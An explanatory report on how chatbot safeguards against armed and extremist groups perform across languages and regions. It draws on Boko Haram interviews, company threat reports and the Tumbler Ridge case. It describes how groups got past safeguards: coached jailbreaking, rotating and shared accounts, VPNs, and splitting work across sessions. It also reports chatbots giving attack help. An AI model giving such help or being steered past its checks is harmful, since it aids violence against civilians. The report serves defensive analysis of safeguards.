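# Do AI safeguards against armed and extremist groups hold across languages and regions?

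## What the safeguards are and where language and region enter

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, in dozens of languages, for anyone with an account. The companies that run them try to prevent them from helping people plan violence by training the models to decline harmful requests, screening prompts and responses, and acting against users who break the rules. Much of the published data for building and testing these safeguards is in English, but people use chatbots around the world, including members of armed groups. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that former fighters from the Nigerian jihadist insurgency say chatbots helped them with bomb-making, planning and propaganda.

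"Armed and extremist groups" here means insurgents fighting a government, organisations on a terrorism list, militias (including those that fight on a government's side) and lone attackers who act for a cause without taking orders. The boundary is disputed. Governments draw up terrorism lists for political as well as legal reasons, and one state may list a movement that its neighbour treats as an ally or a lawful party. Lone attackers are hard to classify for a different reason, since some have no organisation and little doctrine. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, distinguish Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists, and nihilistic or hybrid actors. They argue that a generic "violent extremist content" category hides differences in how these people talk, which symbols they use and what they want from AI.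 An ethnic militia fighting over land fits none of these categories, but it can ask a chatbot the same questions.

### One request, three layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, for help planning an attack on a village. The chatbot is hosted, meaning it runs on its maker's computers and the maker can see the traffic.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which happens before a user sends any request. It follows an earlier phase in which a language model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection, and nothing in that phase teaches it to decline. In one common method of refusal training, direct preference optimization, trainers match each harmful request with a preferred answer that declines it and a rejected answer that complies. They then train the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the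 rejected one. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built such a set for twelve European languages. They had models generate requests from 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack, and ended with more than 4,000 pairs of answers per language. Companies keep their own sets private, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the types of examples used for one domain, biological misuse: invented examples, examples from real use, and mixtures of the two that start from threat scenarios.

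At this layer, the original text collection may contain little Hausa and the refusal examples none. Whether the model declines a request in Hausa then depends on how well refusals learned from English examples carry over. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers selected from about 1,500, concludes that they do not carry over reliably. A region can be missing even when its language is present. Krasnodębska and colleagues translated their crime categories and example prompts from Polish into the other eleven languages, so the Latvian and Portuguese requests come from the same list of crimes. This is sensible for comparing languages, but it does not teach a model which armed groups operate in a particular province.

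If refusal training fails, a safety filter, which is a separate model that screens text, may still flag or block the request or the answer. In ChatGPT, automated tools check prompts, answers and uploaded files. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the result is typically a warning or a blocked response, with a ban only for egregious behaviour.

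Filters learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and developers often get the non-English examples by translation. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, describes how two widely used filters were trained. Meta's Llama Guard 4 learned partly from multilingual examples, some written by experts and some translated. PolyGuard's developers covered 17 languages by using translation models on data derived from an earlier set, WildGuard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages, including Hausa. Its developers first generated all the examples in English, pairing harmful requests with borderline but harmless ones. They then had other models translate the examples, with instructions about script, politeness and loanwords, so that the messages would read as if a native speaker had written them. They held back some examples for testing, from 10 percent in languages with ample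 data to 70 percent in those with the least.

This is a serious effort to include Hausa in a filter. Still, the Hausa examples in such a set are translated from harms that the developers first described in English, so a threat specific to Borno State is included only if it was in the English collection. A model's fluency in a language also does not establish how well it filters content in that language. When OpenAI released an open-weight filter model (one published as a file that anyone can run), it tested the model in 14 languages on general-knowledge questions. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* cautions that those scores do not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy.

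The last layer, account enforcement, concerns the user. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, blocklists, the matching of files against known material, reports from other users, and human review. In some domains a company can also make the model refuse more readily for particular users, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company goes to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing.

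Enforcement relies on filter output, lists and human judgement rather than a single training set, so it can inherit the gaps in earlier layers. If a filter misses a conversation in Hausa, a human reviewer may never see it. A blocklist catches only the names and spellings on it. A reviewer who does not read Hausa has to rely on a translation. A referral to the police helps only if they can act on it, and they may be unable to where insurgents hold the territory. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own laptop, this layer is absent because the developer cannot see the conversations.

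### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text and labelled data they have, and the number of speakers is a poor guide to that. English, Mandarin and Spanish are high-resource languages, and thousands of others are low-resource. A language such as Thai, with a fair amount of text online but far less than Spanish, usually falls in between. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, but *HaloGuard 1.0* classes it as low-resource, along with Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. Lemofouet and colleagues name just three safety benchmarks for African languages, one of which tests refusals in Hausa and three other West African languages.

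The tiers are relative, and they differ between studies. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish as low-resource because they compare it with English, German and French, but it is high-resource compared with Hausa. A finding about "low-resource languages" based on Polish, Czech and Latvian is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards work in the Sahel, and probably an overestimate.

### How English-centred the research has been

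The fullest count comes from Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They found nearly 300, read and labelled them by hand, and excluded the 28 percent unrelated to language model safety.

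The count for 2020 was six papers on English alone and one that covered any other language. For 2024 it was 118 and 35. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about thirty. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent did not name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

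Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, which is true of the absolute numbers because the field grew enormously. The share of papers that covered a language other than English looks flatter, at about 23 percent in 2024 and about 22 percent over the whole five years. The search caught only papers with those two words in the abstract and left out the big machine-learning conferences. Yong and colleagues chose the venues they expected to be the most linguistically diverse, so a wider search might well have found English even more dominant. Another survey, which Krasnodębska and colleagues cite, also found that English dominates, with 113 of 144 safety datasets exclusively in English.

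The companies' own reports showed a similar pattern. Of 24 top-ranked models with a published report, Yong and colleagues found that 20 supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Companies may do work that they do not publish, and practice has changed since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Several of these are major languages of conflict zones, but none is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa.

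### The basic measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The refusal gap is the English refusal rate minus the rate for the same requests in another language. For example, a model that declines 95 of 100 requests in English and 70 of their Hausa translations has a gap of 25 percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get harmful content that succeed by the test's own standard. It is not necessarily 100 percent minus the refusal rate, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something useless.

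A wrongful refusal occurs when a model declines a legitimate request, such as a journalist's question about an insurgent group's history. Uplift is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could have found through ordinary search in similar time. Most of the tests measure refusals, which are easy to count. Uplift is closer to what matters but much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the person could have done without the model.

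In Anthropic's tests across 16 policy areas and the seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without standing instructions, and to 99.53 percent with the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. It wrongly refused 0 percent of benign requests without those instructions and 0.34 percent with them. The tests excluded Anthropic's live monitoring and later investigation, so the real product should be better protected than these rates suggest. Because the figures pool all seven languages, they can't be used to calculate differences in refusal rates between languages.

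Yong and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on averages with older results for ten languages. Vicuna, an early open-weight model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Someone choosing between those two for Bangladesh on the average alone would have picked ChatGPT, when PaLM-2 was the better choice.

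### Three causes of failure

When a chatbot helps a fighter in north-eastern Nigeria, the language of the request may not be the cause. English is Nigeria's official language, so the fighter may have written in English. If the request was in Hausa, language explains the failure only if the model would have refused the same request in English, with everything else held constant. In that case, the remedy is to add more Hausa to the refusal training and the filters, or to translate requests before screening them.

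Safeguards can also fail for a separate reason, a lack of local knowledge, even when the text is in perfect English. Yong and colleagues give a mild example from South-East Asia, where "banana" is an insult for a person of Asian descent who has supposedly taken on Western ways. A filter that treats the word only as a fruit will miss the insult in any language. For armed groups, the equivalent is a commander's nickname, a militia's local name or a village that residents know as a front line. Czerwinsky and Macdonald note that many moderation thresholds centre on obvious names, slogans and prompts, which favours anyone who uses less obvious ones. More translated data will not help much, and someone who knows the region has to supply the knowledge and keep it current.

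These two causes are easy to confuse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The model's Hausa may have been poor, or it may have lacked information about the products. Asking about the same products in English would help distinguish the two explanations.

The third cause is an organised user who keeps trying, which can work without any gap in language or knowledge. Suppose a model declines 99 percent of harmful requests in English and 95 percent in Hausa. If each try were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in twenty tries would be about 18 percent in English and 64 percent in Hausa. Real tries are not independent. A model may decline the same request every time, and a practised user learns from each refusal, so the true figures could be higher or lower.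 But persistence can turn a refusal gap of four points into a large difference in outcome, and it can get harmful answers from a fairly good model even where the gap is zero. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra accounts for this by passing the model at a given number of attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

Better refusals slow such a user down, but stopping him takes account enforcement, because only there can his requests be linked to one person. Even that may not work. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks assumes that a user can spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, products and accounts.

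## How armed groups have used chatbots

Until mid-2026, most public evidence about armed groups and AI came from material that the groups and their supporters posted online, so most of it concerned propaganda. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) called terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa "emerging, with little sophistication". Its Nigerian example was a Boko Haram faction that used AI to edit videos and written messages.

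Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed people who had been inside the insurgency instead. Her report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, came out on 10 July 2026. It gives a very different picture, with trained staff, paid accounts and questions about weapons and tactics.

### The interviews

Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and has split into two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is aligned with Islamic State, and the other faction is known as JAS, the initials of the movement's original Arabic name. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a detailed summary in an American homeland-security magazine. ADF Magazine, which the US military's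 Africa Command publishes, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

Such people are hard to reach. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of trust-building. Her sample is large for this kind of research. *Is Education Haram?*, a study by Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues of how former members see Western schooling, drew on 18 interviews and group conversations. Still, Juelich's 57 interviews were with only 27 people, about two each.

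Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates her interviews with former fighters to summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) incorrectly gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The earlier years belong to the period the former fighters talked about, which runs from 2023 to the first half of 2025.

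### What the former fighters described

They named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before an attack, members asked about captured weapons, faulty equipment and the design of explosive devices. They asked for tactical advice during operations and about what had gone wrong afterwards. They also used chatbots for operational security and work on drones.

Boko Haram captures much of its equipment from Nigerian soldiers. A commander with an unfamiliar weapon used to contact someone in the wider jihadist network, then wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast conversation with the terrorism scholars Daniel Byman and Tricia Bacon, Juelich said that commanders now type the details into a chatbot and get help at once. One former fighter told her that the group had sent 200 men on an attack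 and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

Only mid-ranking and senior commanders could use a chatbot, which is consistent with the group's restrictions on phones and internet access. Juelich attributes this to leaders who rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers. Fighters took their questions to a commander or a member of a dedicated AI unit, who asked the chatbot and passed back the answer. Both factions had such units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at 5 to 20 people. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria.

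Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives also taught the group these skills, visiting repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and used a projector, one former member said in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. They supplied laptops, which Chow reports came with encryption software and a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. They taught commanders how to phrase requests and how to jailbreak the models, which means getting answers the models would otherwise refuse to give. Former JAS members said they were also trained, through different jihadist contacts.

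Chatbots sometimes made things up, and one interviewee said members still had to "supplement with our brain". Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the group had carried them out badly. Members saw their shortage of technical experts as the main limit on what they could get from chatbots.

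Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich heard that leaders had discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach. She writes that the group's actual use of AI "remains conventional", as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

### Refusals and the language of the requests

The chatbots refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, and companies suspended accounts, but former members called the refusals manageable. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said, according to HSToday. Trained users who could not get past a refusal alone could ask an outside trainer for help or try another company's chatbot. They switched accounts when one was blocked or became risky to use.

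This is the organised user who keeps trying, and he works against all three layers of protection at once. Coaching helps him get past refusal training and safety filters. Spare accounts make account enforcement less effective, because he can switch to another account after a ban. With six chatbots to choose from, his chance of getting an answer depends on the least strict one. The VPNs and the foreign help with subscriptions might also keep a company from recognising that an account used in Borno State is Nigerian.

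In her conversation with Byman and Bacon, Juelich said that members had "apparently" prompted mostly in English and Arabic. This is a general impression that does not link particular refusals or failures to particular languages, so the study cannot show that language caused the failures. If her impression is correct, language is less likely to have been the main cause, because many of the failures must have happened in English, the language in which companies have done most of their safety work.

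The AI units can also choose which language to use with a chatbot. A fighter can ask his question in Hausa or Kanuri, two of the main languages of the region, and a unit member can type it in English. So the languages a group speaks are a poor guide to the languages it uses with chatbots. Juelich pointed out that models score fairly high on Hausa benchmarks, especially for accuracy, so a unit that found a chatbot more compliant in Hausa could switch to it and probably still get usable answers.

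The effect of a filter's lack of local knowledge is just as hard to isolate. A filter might need that knowledge to assess a question about a particular village or commander, but not one about a captured rifle.

### How far to trust the testimony

Someone who described a 2023 training session in an early 2026 interview was recalling events from more than two years earlier. Former fighters may also play down their own part in the violence, or make the group sound more advanced to a researcher asking about AI. Juelich found strong enthusiasm for the technology inside the group, and enthusiasts tend to credit a new tool with gains that had several causes.

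Another problem is that a fighter who received an answer from an AI unit had only the unit's word that it came from a chatbot. The seniority of Juelich's interviewees makes this less serious, since the rules let mid-ranking commanders use the chatbots themselves. But the evidence is still testimony rather than chat logs, which would show which model answered, in which language and after how many refusals. The companies hold any logs that survive.

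Former members of both factions described outside training and dedicated units, which supports the study's account because the factions are rivals and learned from different contacts. The former members could have compared stories after they left, but it is hard to see why they would have invented the same organisational arrangements, including who was allowed to ask the chatbots questions.

Outside evidence supports part of one episode. ISWAP commanders reportedly consulted a chatbot after defensive trenches had stopped a motorcycle assault on an army base. Fighters then practised jumping the trenches, and eighteen died in training while eight mastered the jump, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI. The entry's editor provisionally matches the story to an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, in which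 fighters on motorcycles crossed defensive trenches, according to a Nigerian press report from the time. That report, which covers the state governor's praise for the army for defeating the attackers, does not mention AI. If the match is right, the press report corroborates the jump but not the chatbot's role, and the attack failed despite the new tactic.

The accounts also stop in the first half of 2025, so they concern older models. Companies told Juelich that their safeguards had improved since then, but her study did not test the newer safeguards. The models have also become more capable, so a harmful answer that gets through may now be more useful, and we can't determine from these accounts which change matters more.

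Juelich claims, in a passage that ADF Magazine quotes, that users had got around "some safeguards". *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, overstates this by saying Juelich's study demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass all guardrails. The word "easily" also fits poorly with a programme that had foreign trainers, dedicated staff and reserve accounts.

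### Cases elsewhere

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist use of their services, keeps the broadest count. Its incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to an announcement reposted by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The tracker counts only cases in which the attacker or plotter used AI as an "operational assistant", which excludes propaganda. It covers mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism, so it can include attackers with no political cause.

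The death figure counts all deaths linked to the cases, whether or not they would have happened without AI. An attack's deaths count in full even if the attacker asked a chatbot only one minor question. The tracker also includes only public cases, so it misses any that police and companies have not disclosed, and it cannot show what share of attackers use chatbots.

Public cases also come disproportionately from countries where police announce arrests and courts hear evidence in public. ICCT counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, but looked only at Europe and North America. Insurgents who control territory rarely appear in police or court records, so interviews are an especially important source for north-eastern Nigeria.

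Evidence from other regions is thin. Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, according to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The finding does not show whether the answers helped. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that observers believe the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has used AI in its drone operations in Mali. It also reports that supporters of extremist groups share ChatGPT subscriptions, which would make account enforcement harder because one account no longer corresponds to one person.

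More reports about jihadists and Grok appeared on 18 September 2026. Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* ("Ask Grok", 2026) describes fighters using chatbots for help with explosives, attack planning and battlefield problems. The Greek outlet credits Al Jazeera for part of its material and also relies on the Cambridge study and former Boko Haram members. Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) is a similar story from the same day, in which former members describe an organised network that exchanged techniques. These reports repeat much of what Juelich published in July, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

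Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, told Byman and Juelich that the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab seemed to be somewhat behind Boko Haram in using AI. American air strikes had made its leaders wary of phones and the internet. The group was also trying to spread drone skills that some members had learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and any organisation struggles to absorb two new technologies at once. The Somali government was using AI-assisted cameras to track vehicles in the capital and was about to deploy a system for monitoring social media in Somali. Bacon said that she did not know everything al-Shabaab was doing and that the pressure might yet push it towards AI. Her account suggests that Juelich's findings in Nigeria may not hold for jihadist groups in general.

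### How much the chatbots added

Sceptics accept that armed groups use AI but doubt that it gives them new powers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts that groups will adopt commercial and open-source tools opportunistically, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. Bacon, who takes a similar view, spoke of improvements of 5 or 10 percent, perhaps 20, in particular activities and only in some organisations. Those figures are her informal judgement, since nobody has measured the effect.

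Much of the Nigerian testimony fits this view. Armies understood the value of small, well-coordinated units long before chatbots existed, and a foreign trainer could have taught ISWAP the same lesson. A search engine can often identify a weapon from its markings, and the group had internet access. A measure of uplift should therefore compare the chatbot with a search engine, as well as with waiting for a reply from the network, as the group did before. Compared with a search engine, the chatbot's added help with captured weapons may be fairly small.

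Juelich agrees that for now the gains are mostly in efficiency, but she argues that they compound and can eventually let a group solve a problem that had defeated it before. Interviewees told her that ISWAP had long experimented with arming drones, had searched the internet and had received foreign help, but that AI supplied the specific answers that finally made it work. She thinks people who ask whether AI creates "new" capabilities often set the bar too high. Armed drones were already used in warfare but were new to ISWAP, just as chemical weapons already exist but would be new to nearly every terrorist group.

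The drone story is the best evidence against the sceptics, but it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from it because ISWAP had three kinds of help at once. The chatbot may have supplied what the group was missing, or months of trial and error may have brought the group close to success anyway. HSToday notes that the study contains no measure of how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and no claim that AI made possible any attack that could not have happened otherwise. On that evidence, it is reasonable to claim that AI made the group more efficient but unproven that it gave the group new abilities, though Juelich is right that efficiency gains can kill people.

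How much a chatbot helps may also depend on who is using it. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is narrowing the gap between intent and expertise. If so, people with no one to teach them have the most to gain. ISWAP already had trainers, battlefield experience and a foreign network, while a lone attacker may have only the chatbot. Bacon worries about a rarer kind of group, which has both the intent and some scientific skill. Her example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. She also wondered what would become of organisations that are founded now and use AI from the start.

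*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI could make attacks more likely not only by improving plotters' skills but also by making them harder to detect, for instance by reducing their need to contact other people for support. Juelich's interviewees described such a change. An ISWAP commander with a question about a captured weapon once had to message someone in the jihadist network, and an intelligence service might have intercepted the message. The commander could now ask a chatbot instead. If the chatbot ran on a company's servers, that company was the only outsider able to notice the question.

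## How companies detect violent groups and act on reports

A company that hosts a chatbot can act on a dangerous conversation even after the chatbot has answered. Usually, a signal flags the conversation, people review it, and the company searches for related accounts before banning those involved. Sometimes the company also tells the police, fixes the model or its filters, warns other companies or publishes the case. The fullest recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the operations in detail but discloses much less about the filters and people that found them.

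### Signals and human review

A blocked request can be enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety filters stopped a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Staff looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

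Other cases began with the company's own investigators or with outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on ChatGPT led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Academics can also alert companies. Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google on her Boko Haram findings before publishing them, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Anthropic doesn't credit a government tip in any of its case studies, although a company might have to keep one confidential.

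After an automated system flags an account, people review it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes one such case in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister. An automated system flagged a violent user's account, and people then decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case should go to the police.

Neither O'Leary nor Anthropic says which languages the reviewers read or the monitoring filters cover. They also don't say how many conversations the filters flag, how many of those a person reads, or how these numbers differ between languages. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether a region produces few cases because few people there misuse chatbots or because the company misses the misuse.

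Anthropic's published cases offer some indirect evidence that it can detect users who work in languages other than English. Its investigators dealt with material in Persian, Bengali, Russian, Chinese and Syrian Arabic. But Anthropic does not mention any language indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa, even in its cases from Kenya, Mali and the Central African Republic. It also does not disclose whether native speakers reviewed the foreign-language material or software translated it. A reviewer who relies on translation may understand a sentence but miss that a nickname in it refers to a militia commander.

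Many of the signals that exposed these operations had little to do with language. Anthropic noticed one network of fake news sites when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Shared network addresses and identical output formats look the same in Hausa as in English. Influence operations leave many such traces because they publish in bulk, but a commander who types a few questions a week about a captured rifle leaves hardly any. To detect the commander, the company depends on a filter that works in the language of those questions. Gaps in filters' language coverage therefore probably matter more for armed groups than for most of the operations in the threat reports.

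### Linking accounts to a group

An account may look harmless until investigators connect it to others. They find these connections partly through technical traces, such as a commercial VPN connection that appeared in two related Chinese surveillance cases, and partly through what users reveal. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude. Anthropic says how confident it is in some of its attributions, but it rarely publishes enough for an outsider to check them.

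The case closest to this subject is a weapons cell in northern Yemen. According to Anthropic, the cell's members were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once and gave each a role, such as writing or checking code.

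Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members concealed the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed it. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic does not name the Houthis, the armed movement that has governed much of northern Yemen for about a decade. The location and scale of the programmes make a link plausible, but the company has not reported one or said which language the cell used. It describes an organised user who keeps trying and splits up the work. Splitting up the work would succeed in any language against a filter that checks each conversation separately.

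### Why bans work poorly against a group

Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the Yemeni cell. By then, the members had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. A ban stops future help but can't take back finished software or an answer someone has written down.

A ban stops less future help if the group can get back in quickly. Suppose a company takes D days to find each account and the group takes R days to replace it. The group then has access for D / (D + R) of the time. If D is 30 and R is 2, the group has access 94 percent of the time. If the company cuts detection to three days, the figure falls to 60 percent. But if the group already has a spare account open, R is close to zero and the ban barely interrupts its access. Former Boko Haram members described such an arrangement, with staff who managed accounts on several platforms.

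Anthropic's cases suggest that R is often small. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days of the May 2026 ban and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. In Bangladesh, one man producing fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Commercial resellers make replacement even easier. One reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days, and when it was banned, each customer could find another reseller.

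DW reports that supporters of Islamic State and right-wing groups share prompts, links to conversations and ChatGPT subscriptions. The name on the payment card may therefore belong to someone who never asked about weapons. After a ban, each person who used the account can move to another member's account that has no recorded violations.

But sharing an account also makes a group easier to detect and ban. If ten people use one account, their suspicious questions pile up in one place, and a single ban cuts off all ten. A group is harder for a company to detect and cut off when it shares many accounts and spreads its questions thinly across them.

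Identity checks could slow the replacement of banned accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Its examples of unsupported countries are China, Russia and Iran, so an account in Nigeria would not trigger a check because of its location alone. A group with helpers abroad, as ISWAP reportedly had, could also ask someone with a clean record to pass the check.

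A banned user can also go to a competitor. The virus researchers' platform automatically switched to a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

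### The Tumbler Ridge account

Banning an account does little to stop someone who may be about to kill, and only the police can do much more. OpenAI had to decide whether to involve them in June 2025, when it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The attack killed eight people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

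OpenAI's automated system had flagged the conversations as possible warnings of real violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This account comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the American law firm Edelson that draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's policy on contacting police at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary writes that reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning in what they could see.

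After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed it. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police.

In her letter, dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess how readily its automated systems flag violence. The company had already loosened its referral criteria "several months" earlier, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria.

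The standard has changed less than that suggests. O'Leary still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", so OpenAI has mainly changed what it accepts as evidence of one. Going by her dates, the looser criteria may have been in place before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have reported this case to the police in time by reviewing accounts it had banned under the old criteria. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

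Looser criteria also lead companies to report more innocent people to the police. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts in a year, of which five belong to future attackers. If they refer four of the five, and wrongly refer 2 percent of everyone else, the police receive four real warnings and about 200 false ones. If bad translation raises that 2 percent to 10 percent, the police receive about 1,000 false warnings with the same four real ones. This imbalance is typical of any search for something rare, and it gets worse where reviewers understand the language poorly.

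The known failures in this case were the referral decision and the missed second account, and neither came from a gap in language or local knowledge. The filter caught the conversations, people read them, and the Canadian police could have taken a call. A company whose filter worked perfectly in Hausa could still make both mistakes.

The family of a girl who was gravely injured in the attack is suing OpenAI, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes media reports from September 2026 suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If it did, the safeguards also failed earlier, when the model should have refused.

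### Referral where the state is at war

Canada's ministers could ask OpenAI to set up direct contact with Canadian police and expect the police to investigate fairly. But if a filter flagged a user in Bamako who seemed to belong to JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate fighting the Malian state, the obvious recipient of a referral would be the Malian security services, which are a party to the conflict.

In one of Anthropic's cases involving those same services, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence agency. The platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil society members.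 A mistaken referral could lead these forces to a reporter who had asked about JNIM's tactics.

Reports can also be malicious. In the Central African Republic, the propaganda operation tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. Someone willing to make such accusations could also send a company a false tip about an opponent's account. Anthropic found Chinese security bodies describing Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism, and a government tip might use similar language.

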